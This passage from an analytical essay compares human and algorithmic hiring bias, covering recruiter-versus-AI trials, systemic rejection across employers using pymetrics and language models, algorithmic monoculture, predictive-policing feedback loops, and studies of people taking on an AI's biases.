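It is also unclear how much of these gaps is due to discrimination. The recruiters could not see names, photographs or sex, so they were not reacting to a name as employers did in the American experiments. The pool included every available CV, whether or not the person could do the job. If the portal handles many vacancies in trades where most qualified people are men, the ratio will fall below 1 even if nobody treats women unfairly. But Kaya and Bogers also compared people within the same job category and found that men had an advantage in about 85 per cent of the 87 categories. Even in childcare, where most of the CVs were women's, recruiters contacted men at a higher rate.

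### Interviews where the model favoured women

The economist Mallory Avery and co-authors found the opposite in the United States. Their 2024 paper reports two experiments using a real web developer vacancy. In one, they told some of the 726 interested applicants that AI would assess their written interview answers and told the rest that a hiring team would. Being told it would be AI raised women's completion rate by about 18 percentage points, from 52 per cent, and lowered men's by about 13, from 60 per cent. Women in a separate survey of tech workers expected less bias from AI than from people.

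In the other experiment, 507 people who worked in tech, most of them with hiring experience, each gave two male and two female applicants a score out of 100. Evaluators who saw first names gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when the names were hidden. Evaluators who saw the names and the AI's score for each applicant rated men only about one point higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

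Avery and colleagues read this as evidence that showing AI scores removes the bias, but their data do not quite support that for average scores. The difference between a three-point gap in one group and a one-point gap in another may be due to chance, and when they tested it directly, it was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). It was significant at the 90th percentile, where hiring decisions usually fall. For average scores, the evidence for hiding names was stronger, and employers can do that without AI.

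Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial for *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised three tech jobs and had 1,019 recorded interviews scored by both professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI, which its vendor had trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts. Because the recruiters and the AI judged the same people, the trial avoids the main weakness of the Jobindex data.

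Men made up 59 per cent of the interviewees, 62.9 per cent of the quarter that the recruiters rated highest, and 48.1 per cent of the quarter that the AI rated highest. People from under-represented racial minorities made up 32 per cent of the interviewees, about 30 per cent of the recruiters' top quarter, and about 37 per cent of the AI's.

The AI's shortlist was more diverse than the recruiters', but not necessarily less biased. The recruiters selected women at about 0.85 times the rate of men (the impact ratio), while the AI selected men at about 0.64 times the rate of women. The AI's ratio is further from equality and below the 0.8 warning line. The shortlists don't show which candidates gave the better interviews, so they can't establish whether the AI was unfair to men or the recruiters were unfair to women.

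Avery and colleagues checked the candidates' LinkedIn profiles a year later to compare the scores against an outside standard. A candidate who scored one standard deviation higher with the AI was about seven percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with about four points for the recruiters' score. This favours the AI, but its score explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in who found a new job. The difference between the two scores was also just short of statistically significant for that outcome, though it was significant for seniority. Finding a job also depends on the judgement of other employers, who have biases of their own. Some may have used the same AI, since more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 used the platform that supplied it.

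The comparison was also uneven because the recruiters watched or listened to the candidates, while the AI read a transcript. Some of the apparent difference between people and machines could therefore come from hearing a voice rather than reading a text. Giving some recruiters only the transcripts would test this. If their shortlists then resembled the AI's, the remedy would be to have recruiters work from transcripts.

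Inconsistency among the recruiters probably contributed as well. When all four scored the same 100 interviews, their scores had a correlation of 0.66, so a candidate's result depended partly on which recruiter scored them. The recruiters' scores also drifted upwards over the working day, while the AI applied the same standard to every interview.

Finally, many applicants dropped out before the system scored them. Only 40 per cent of those invited to record an interview did so, compared with 85 per cent who continued when they only had to confirm their interest. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. Someone auditing only the scores would see that the system shortlisted many women, but would miss the women who had already dropped out.

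### Recruiters who resembled a coin toss

*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025), an Inter-American Development Bank paper, examines how closely human choices resemble a machine's. In 2020 the researchers hired 277 recruiters in Ecuador. Each recruiter filled ten vacancies, choosing between two candidates for each. The candidates were roughly equal in education and experience, but in most pairs they differed in sex, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants. The researchers later gave the same pairs to teams of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that has since been superseded. Some agents received only the basic task. Others also received a particular recruiter's profile to imitate, and one team saw only the information that recruiter had opened. Another team chose at random.

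To put everyone on one scale, Abril and colleagues borrowed a model from educational testing. The answer key for each pair was the candidate whom most of the basic agents preferred. The probability that recruiter *i* agrees with the key on pair *j* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(*m*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

Here *m* is how machine-like the recruiter is, *b* is the value of *m* at which a recruiter has an even chance of agreeing on that pair, and *a* is how sharply the pair separates machine-like recruiters from others.

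The average human scored 1.77 standard deviations below the average basic agent and only 0.30 above the average random chooser. Agents that imitated a recruiter scored closer to the humans, but a gap remained. A mixture of 89 per cent random choosers and 11 per cent basic agents best reproduced the human scores. Abril and colleagues point out that tossing a coin is fair when two candidates are equally good, so on this view the humans' inconsistency brought them closer to fairness than the machine.

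That conclusion goes further than the scale allows. The scale measures agreement with the AI's preferences, not which groups lose out. A recruiter who always rejected the migrant would score like someone choosing at random if the AI's preferences had nothing to do with migration. An agent that always chose the candidate with two more months of experience would count as highly machine-like without discriminating against anybody. The scale also uses the basic agents' own choices as its standard, so they were bound to score well on it. The study does establish that the model applied its preferences, whatever they were, much more consistently than the recruiters applied theirs.

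### Why the results conflict

Dividing women's selection rate by men's puts two of these studies on a common measure. The ratio is 0.81 for the Danish recruiters and about 0.85 for the American ones. It is 0.70 for the Danish model and about 1.55 for the American one. The recruiters' ratios are similar, but the models' differ in both size and direction, since the Danish model selected men at a higher rate and the American model selected women at a higher rate.

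The two tools' results probably differ because the tools were trained differently. Jobindex trained its model on the responses of candidates whom recruiters had chosen to contact, some of them from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. The American vendor used experts' ratings of interview answers. Since both the labels and the people sampled were different, there was little reason to expect the same bias from both tools, and a finding about one tool is weak evidence about machines in general.

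The similarity between the two groups of recruiters may be a coincidence, because their figures use different baselines. Suppose a portal holds the CVs of 500 men and 500 women, including 100 male and 50 female electricians. A recruiter looking for an electrician contacts 20 of the male electricians and 10 of the female ones. That is 4 per cent of all the men and 2 per cent of all the women, a ratio of 0.5, but 20 per cent of the electricians of each sex, a ratio of 1. The Jobindex figures use the wider kind of baseline, while the American baseline is people who had applied for a particular kind of job and finished an interview.

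The remaining studies measured other things. The 2024 experiment compared average scores, where a small gap can hide a larger one among the top candidates, and the Ecuador study measured resemblance. Someone could accurately cite a recent study to argue either that machines are fairer than people or that they are less fair.

### What a fair comparison needs

An employer deciding whether to replace its recruiters with a model could run a better test than any of these studies by combining their strengths. The recruiters and the model would judge the same several hundred recent applicants from the same material, so that one side didn't hear applicants speak while the other only read their words, and each would produce a shortlist of the same length. The employer would then calculate impact ratios among the applicants who met the job's requirements. Separately, it would change the names on some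 applications to see whether this changed either side's decisions.

Equal ratios would not show whether the shortlists were any good. To judge that, the employer needs to know how people perform, and it normally learns this only about those it hires. Hiring a few rejected applicants at random would provide the missing information, but few employers are likely to do this. Tracking candidates' careers on LinkedIn is easier, but it partly measures the opinions of other employers.

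If recruiters will see the model's scores, the employer should test recruiters with scores as a third process, because people take such scores into account without simply copying them. In the 2024 experiment, only 8 per cent of the evaluators' ratings were within five points of the AI's. The employer should assign vacancies to the three processes at random and count everyone who started an application, including those who gave up when they learned how they would be judged.

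It should also report how much its recruiters and branches differ, not only their average. A model with a racial gap of two percentage points would match the average large employer in the Kline experiment. Using that model would narrow the gap at the firms that did most of the discriminating, but widen it at many of the others.

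## Checking whether the same people are refused everywhere

A model used on a large scale can judge many people by one rule, or it can judge the same person repeatedly because every employer that person applies to uses it. Human institutions also apply one rule to many people, so repeated judgment of the same person is the more promising place to look for a difference in kind between machine discrimination and human bias.

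Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and a woman applies to all ten. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1 per cent. If they share one score and one cutoff, the chance is 50 per cent. If they share a score but set different cutoffs, and the most lenient employer rejects 30 per cent of applicants, then all ten reject that same 30 per cent.

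### From a worry to a measurement

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as many deciders relying on the same algorithm. The paper focused on the quality of hiring and mentioned applicants locked out of the market as a separate worry. In its model, two firms hire one person each, one after the other, and each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can sensibly choose the shared ranking and still hire worse recruits overall than if each had used its own. This can happen because the second firm gets the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas its own ranking would give it a separate assessment of the remaining candidates.

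*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to measure how often every decider fails the same person. It divides the observed rate by the rate that chance would produce. Systemic rejection occurs when the failure is a refusal, so that every decider a person applies to rejects them. The paper also extended the idea of monoculture to include similar algorithms as well as identical ones. The researchers expected systems built from shared parts to fail the same people, and the results partly supported this. Training models on the same data reliably increased the overlap, but building them on the same large pretrained model only sometimes did, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task.

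### One vendor and 156 employers

These experiments used research datasets. Studying real hiring requires records of the same people applying to different employers, which a single employer does not have. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other firms. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could remove confidential information but could not veto the findings. The records cover 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

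Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. To build a model for a client, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job and trains the model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model gives each new applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8 per cent of applications scored below 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treated these scores as rejections. They could not see the employers' final decisions, but each position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to read.

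Some people will get rejected everywhere through bad luck alone, so the researchers needed a benchmark. If Anna applied to three positions, the benchmark replaces her with three strangers, one at each position, and asks how often all three would fail. Suppose the positions recommend 60, 50 and 70 per cent of their applicants. The chance of three rejections is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. In general, if applicant *i* applies to a set of positions *A*ᵢ, and position *j* recommends a share *s*ⱼ of its applicants, the chance of rejection everywhere is

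∏ (1 − *s*ⱼ), multiplied over every position *j* in *A*ᵢ

The benchmark is the average of this figure across everyone who made the same number of applications. A similar calculation gives the chance of exactly one recommendation, exactly two, and so on. Together, these chances form a Poisson-binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads from tossing several coins, each with its own bias.

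Systemic rejection exceeded the benchmark at every number of applications. Among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. Among the only 522 who applied to ten, 4 per cent, or about 21 people, got none. If every position had rejected the average 41.8 per cent, chance alone would have produced about 3 per cent for four applications and 0.02 per cent for ten. The study counted positions, not employers, so some people may have applied to different jobs at the same firm.

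Companies' use of the same model explains little of this. Forty-two models served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same model. Most of the excess must therefore come from different models that tended to reject the same people.

The researchers also tested what would have happened if people had applied more widely. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its models, which produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models. No one failed everywhere, and even the least favoured person got recommendations from 52 models. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to models that had at least one real applicant in common with the models that person had actually faced. This left 145 models on average, from which they drew at random. It took 25 applications to bring systemic rejection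 below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 under the benchmark. Applying elsewhere, the usual remedy for rejection, therefore still works against these models, but it takes two and a half times as many applications. Even then, a recommendation only means that a person will consider the applicant.

### Acceptable overall, unequal job by job

Across all applications in the same records, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, above the 0.8 warning line. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar results.

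US guidance, however, measures impact job by job. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a separate ratio for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance, after allowing for the number of positions tested. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions, or 10.62 per cent. Those positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black people. If Black applicants to them had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. Only 5.3 per cent of positions had an adverse impact on Asian applicants, but the shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications, because far more Asian people applied.

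To show how a total can hide such gaps, the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance. Suppose it recommends 80 per cent of Black and 60 per cent of white applicants for the warehouse, and 30 and 50 per cent for finance. If equal numbers apply for each job, both groups average 55 per cent, although the Black-to-white ratio in finance is 0.6. The real data contained few such reversals, since only four of 877 positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. More probably, the many positions with small gaps diluted the few with large ones in the total.

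The vendor, pymetrics, had tried to debias every model to prevent this. Outside researchers it funded had inspected seven models and found that the training did constrain them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not establish why some failed in use, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

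These racial gaps are not evidence of monoculture. If 156 employers had each bought from a different vendor, a tenth of their positions might still have disadvantaged Black applicants. The gaps also don't show that the models were worse than people. Bommasani and colleagues report that the Kline experiment found discrimination against Black-sounding names in 7 per cent of positions, but that figure covers only disparate treatment. About 60 per cent of the pymetrics applicants gave no race, and the gaps among them could be larger or smaller.

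### Whether the shared vendor is the cause

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of systemic rejection may be distinctive to centralised screening. For comparison, they ran the same test on the Kline data. The fictitious applicants there had a new address for each job, so the researchers treated applications with the same name and other test characteristics as coming from one person. Of the 3,105 such "people" with two applications, 58.2 per cent heard from neither employer, compared with a benchmark of 57.7 per cent. When "people" with any number of applications were included, the results differed from the benchmark by no more than chance would explain (p = 0.69).

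This comparison is limited in two ways. Kline's team wrote its résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed the main reason independent employers would reject the same person. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, and employers who notice the same weaknesses will reject the same people without sharing anything. Also, some of the employers in Kline's study used screening software and others did not.

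A simple calculation shows how much such differences could explain. Suppose one applicant in seven is rejected by 88 per cent of positions and everyone else by 34 per cent, and that the positions otherwise decide independently. The overall rejection rate is then 42 per cent, as in the pymetrics data. Among people with four applications, 9.7 per cent would be rejected everywhere, and among those with ten, 4.0 per cent would be. These figures almost exactly match what the researchers observed, though other mixtures would fit too. The data show that something about certain applicants counts against them across positions, but not what it is.

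Applicants who are refused everywhere may suit few of the jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they had no independent measure of ability. The applicants may also have done badly in one sitting of the games. Pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so ten applications may all depend on a single sitting. Comparing people's applications before and after they replayed the games would help to separate these explanations, because low ability would still affect the results of a replay, while one bad sitting would not. The models may also resemble each other because pymetrics built them all with the same 12 core games and the same database of random people for contrast. If single sittings are the cause, the problem is an old one, since universities also judge a candidate on the same school-leaving exam, and the remedy is to allow an earlier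 resit.

Human judges who assess real candidates are not independent either. In the trial by Avery and colleagues, for example, the recruiters' scores had a correlation of 0.66. If scores follow a bell curve, three recruiters with that correlation who each reject half of the candidates will all reject the same 30 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if their scores were independent.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) includes a small direct comparison of people and machines, though in medicine. Two dermatologists and two models judged whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were cancerous, and their answers were checked against biopsies. The two dermatologists made the same mistakes as each other more often than chance would produce. So did the two models, though their overlap was smaller. The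 models' shared mistakes fell more heavily on patients with the darkest skin, for whom both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance. For patients with the lightest skin, they did so 1.5 points less often than expected. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin colour.

On this evidence, human hiring also produces systemic rejection above the level of chance, so this is not a difference in kind between humans and machines. There may still be a large difference in degree. Finding out would require sending the same real applicants to recruiters at ten firms and to the models of ten firms, then counting the people whom all ten reject in each case, which none of these studies did.

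### Language models that fail together

An employer that wants to avoid a dominant vendor can now screen résumés with a general-purpose language model from any of dozens of companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make independent decisions. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that errors may converge as models improve.

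Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When 20 firms used a variety of models, about 20 per cent got none, which is still far more than the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms chose independently. The researchers acknowledge that some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

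Language models seem to make more similar forecasting errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from separate research, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Toups and colleagues found the opposite pattern among dermatologists. Whether people or machines agree more in their mistakes probably depends on the task and on whether the people had the same training.

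Newer models show the same tendency in hiring. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models from ten developers before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Each model chose repeatedly between two invented job candidates. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. If each model's preference had been an independent coin toss, the rate would have been about 1 per cent.

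Most of the increase seems to have come from models agreeing about qualifications, which is what employers want from them. Their demographic biases also became more alike, though much less so, and older candidates fared worst. The models excluded 20.1 per cent of candidates whose graduation dates put them over 45, compared with 14.5 per cent of those under 35. These rates probably overstate what would happen in a real market, because each candidate faced the same single rival for all ten models, so one strong rival, rather than ten different pools of applicants, could account for all ten rejections. The age gap is harder to dismiss, because the researchers gave the same profiles both early and late graduation dates.

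Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that comparing vendors two at a time is not enough to find the errors they all share. Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants, and any two of them both reject a quarter, as they would if they decided independently. All three might reject the same quarter of applicants, or there might be no applicant whom all three reject. Chen tested 67 current models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2 per cent, although the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent was only 17 problems, and results in mathematics may not carry over to hiring, but the proof applies to any kind of decision. An auditor therefore has to count the people whom every employer rejects. An individual employer cannot do this because it does not see its applicants' other applications, but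 a large vendor could, and so could a regulator with several vendors' records.

Improving the models one at a time may not help those people much. Toups and colleagues followed commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text from 2020 to 2022. When one system improved, the cases that all its competitors got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10 per cent of the improvement.

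### When the number of places is fixed

More systemic rejection at the screening stage need not leave more people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Sharing one changes only which ten. The first employer hires the top person on the shared list, the second hires the runner-up, and so on until the jobs are filled.

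Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that a whole racial group will be shut out. A shared algorithm will shut the group out if it ranks every member at the bottom, but with separate algorithms people can also end up jobless by coming second everywhere. Which arrangement is riskier depends on how biased the available algorithms are. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect in one list than in the combined effect of many, which applies Mullainathan's argument about individual models to a whole market.

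The simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this. When each firm had one job to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better under a shared model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. The firms did worse, since the model's errors excluded some of the strongest applicants. The loss may be modest, as *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a limit on the total welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

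Loans are different from jobs because lenders can approve more people if more of them pass. A shared score with a fixed cutoff therefore leaves more people without credit than different scores would. Hedden and Raghavan accept this reasoning for fixed cutoffs. They object only to applying it to hiring, where it assumes that using different algorithms creates more jobs. So a regulator should worry more about a shared credit score than about an equally accurate shared hiring tool, at least when counting how many people go without. For hiring, it is more useful to ask who goes without and whether they have anything in common besides a low score.

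## Checking whether the bias fades, lasts or grows

Decades of hiring experiments contradict the idea that human prejudice weakens as attitudes change and staff move on. People who think machine bias is a different problem tend to hold this idea, and they expect software, by contrast, to keep applying what it learned.

### How long human bias lasts

*Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* (Pager, 2017) pooled all 28 available field experiments on hiring discrimination against African Americans and Latinos in the United States, covering 55,842 applications. From 1989 onwards, white applicants received 36 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants and 24 per cent more than Latinos. The gap between white and Black applicants did not change over 25 years, but there was modest evidence that the gap between white and Latino applicants narrowed.

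Lincoln Quillian, who also worked on that study, and John Lee then combined 90 experiments conducted in six countries between 1969 and 2019. They found no change in hiring discrimination on average, according to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023). Discrimination fell in France, though only from very high to high, and rose in the Netherlands. It also rose against applicants of Middle Eastern or North African origin after the 1990s. Their 2022 draft of the study, *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities*, notes that Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert did find a decline in Europe between 2005 and 2020, though they did not examine countries separately or allow for differences in experimental method.

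White-named applicants received only 9 per cent more replies than black-named ones in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, but this is weak evidence of progress. *Do black lives matter to employers*, an experiment in Boston and Philadelphia, found a gap of 37 per cent shortly before the killing of George Floyd in 2020. Kline's team applied only to very large companies, which probably explains more of the difference than the date does.

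Most of the managers who answered applications in 1989 must have retired or changed jobs by the end of this period, and their successors discriminated about as much. Waiting for biased people to leave has therefore not reduced hiring discrimination, at least against Black applicants in the United States, and a model's bias would have to last for decades to be more persistent.

Employers often train their staff to make bias fade faster, but the evidence that this changes hiring is weak. Mullainathan judged the effects of implicit-bias training modest at best. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) included a small test of one part of such training in an experiment with 528 people who screened résumés. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair, for example, white faces with words for high status. Many workplace courses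 use this test. Taking it first shifted participants' choices by about 13 percentage points towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the screening followed within minutes, so the experiment did not test whether any benefit lasts.

Changing hiring procedures looks more promising than changing recruiters' minds. *Tools for fairness* reports two laboratory experiments in which recruiters discriminated less when they relied more on structured selection. This fits Kline's finding that firms with centralised hiring had smaller racial gaps. Quillian favours making employers record and publish the race of the people they hire, partly because a poor record would expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity.

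### A rule that stays put

People sometimes lose a bias through practice. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more happy or more sad on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad. People answered "sad" 56.7 per cent of the time in the first block of trials and 51.9 per cent in later blocks. A trained model does not improve through practice like this, because it gives the same application the same score until someone retrains or replaces it.

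A fixed model's inability to improve with practice is less of a disadvantage than it seems, because racial discrimination in hiring has not faded with practice, unlike the error about faces. People's judgments can also change without improving, as with the recruiters whose scores rose over the working day. An auditor who has tested a fixed model knows how it will score the same applications months later.

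A fixed rule can still do more harm as circumstances change. Suppose the firm whose model penalised part-time staff for lower total sales now opens most of its jobs to them. More part-timers will apply, many of them women, so the same rule will turn away more women than before.

### Patrols that confirm themselves

Retraining a model on recent data should solve that problem, but it can create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they come across, so a district with more patrols produces more records, and the software then sends more patrols there.

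Ensign and colleagues represented this process with an urn of coloured balls. In their model, a town has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the ball goes back with a new one of the same colour. Otherwise it goes back alone.

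Suppose the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on a visit to either district, but the urn starts with ten red balls and five black ones because the police used to patrol A more. The chance of adding a red ball is 10/15 × 0.10, and the chance of adding a black one is 5/15 × 0.10. On average, new records arrive in the old ratio of two to one. The mix eventually settles at a level that depends on chance, but A's expected share of the patrols stays at two-thirds. The officer cannot learn from the records that the districts have equal crime, however long the patrols continue.

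Now suppose that the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, and that the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour. The chance that the next new ball is black is

(50 × 0.11) ÷ (50 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.11) = 52.4 per cent

The first step is correct, because 52.4 per cent is B's true share of the crime. But once black balls make up 52.4 per cent of the urn, the difference in crime counts twice, because the officer goes to B more often and also finds slightly more crime on each visit there. As a result, 54.8 per cent of new balls are black. When the urn is 70 per cent black, 72 per cent of new balls are black. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

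With rates this close, however, the town would need to record more than a trillion crimes before the urn was 90 per cent black, assuming new balls arrived exactly at the average rates. The process is faster when crime rates differ more. It is also faster when the software discards old records, because new ones then make up more of the total. PredPol, the commercial product that Ensign and colleagues examined, learns only from records covering a limited period.

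They also ran the urn on drug-crime data from Oakland, California. The police had recorded 609 incidents in the district with the most and seven in another, a ratio of 87 to one. Estimates based on public health data put the ratio of actual drug use at less than 1.6 to one, so the first district should have received 61 per cent of the patrols. With a small share of old records disappearing each day, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to that district.

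Including residents' crime reports reduces the problem, since these records do not depend on where officers went. If the town with rates of 10 and 11 per cent gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives district A 46.4 per cent of the patrols, only slightly below the correct 47.6 per cent. But the formula assumes that residents report crime equally reliably in both districts, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they do not.

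The proposed correction is to discard records from each district in proportion to how often the officer goes there. Suppose the officer finds 90 crimes in 900 days in district A and 11 crimes in 100 days in district B. Discarding 90 per cent of A's records leaves 9, and discarding 10 per cent of B's leaves 9.9, which restores the true ratio of 10 to 11. A police force could do this without seeing the software's code, because the correction changes only the input data. In simulations of PredPol's method with this correction, patrols fluctuated around the correct shares.

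These findings come from proofs and simulations, not from observing a real city. A police chief who sends patrols wherever officers made the most arrests last year will create the same loop without a computer. The correction requires knowing how likely each patrol was to be sent. Software can log that probability, but a chief working by instinct cannot easily supply it. Feedback loops therefore do not make machine bias different in kind, and this one may be easier to correct in a machine.

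### Rejected applicants leave no record

The problem is harder in hiring and lending. As Ensign and colleagues point out, a hiring system gets feedback only on the people the employer hires. An officer who seldom visits a district still finds some crime there, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

In Creel and Hellman's example, a lender's model rejects everyone from one college because the few past borrowers from there happened to default. Since the lender no longer lends to the college's graduates, their record can't improve, however reliable later graduates are. If those few had repaid, the lender would have approved more graduates, some would have defaulted, and the next model would have been trained on those defaults. Retraining on the lender's own records can correct a model that overestimates how reliably a group repays, but not one that rejects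 the whole group.

The lender has no new records from the college, so discarding surplus records will not help. To get some, it would have to lend to some applicants whom the model rejects. That would cost money in the short term, and the lender does not know that it lacks the information it would gain.

A manager who never hires from a certain college does not learn from the mistake either. But when lenders decide independently, one may approve applicants another rejects, and their repayments may then appear in credit files that the other lender can read. If every lender uses the same model and cutoff, no one produces that evidence. This uniformity, known as algorithmic monoculture, could therefore make a bias last longer as well as shut people out of more places. Redlining had much the same effect without computers, because banks that refused to lend in black neighbourhoods never found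 out how many of the loans would have been repaid.

### What people learn from a biased machine

Staff who have used a biased model may keep its bias after their employer withdraws it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at squares of dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples, and diagnosed each one by which colour was more common. Some participants also saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which were right for 50 of the 60 samples but wrong for all ten in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark.

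In one experiment with 199 participants, people with the AI misjudged 35 per cent of those misleading samples, compared with 6 per cent for people without it. When the researchers took the AI away, the first group's error rate fell to 18 per cent, still well above the other group's 5 per cent. In a later experiment with 197 people, taking the AI away lowered the rate only from 37 to 33 per cent, although about four in five participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes. Practising without the AI first did not protect people, as their error rate rose from 7 to 37 per cent once they had it.

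These participants kept making the error for the rest of the session, but the session was short and they had no previous opinion about the samples, so this is weak evidence about what staff would do over months. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites one case study from real work, in which Kwong and colleagues reported that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

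Vicente and Matute ran new experiments to test whether warnings help. People told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time were less likely to pick up its bias than people told it was right 80 per cent of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. Even with a warning, people who used the AI made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

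A model can also enlarge a bias before people learn it. Glickman and Sharot's 50 participants answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time overall, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time. The network enlarged the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When little in the pictures predicts the label, a network makes the fewest errors by favouring the more common label. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training one network on random labels, 53 per cent of them "sad", and it answered "sad" every time. Another network, trained on accurate labels with 3 per cent switched to "sad", had a bias of only three points.

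Glickman and Sharot then showed the original network's answers to 50 new people, who gave their own answer on each trial before seeing the network's. The participants began with no overall bias, but by the last block they were answering "sad" 61 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran the whole sequence with people in place of the network. A second group saw the first group's answers and then made its own judgements, which a third group saw. The bias did not grow significantly at either step.

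Of the four mechanisms, this comes closest to a difference in kind, because the machine amplified a bias that the human chain did not. But the machine's output was only part of the cause. When Glickman and Sharot presented human answers as an AI's, the people who saw them also became more biased, reaching about 55 per cent. An ordinary remedy, more accurate labels, prevented the amplification. In another of their tasks, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves.

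Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. They asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Before and after seeing some of these images, participants looked at six faces of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32 to 38 per cent, but did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead. The researchers did not test how long the change lasted.

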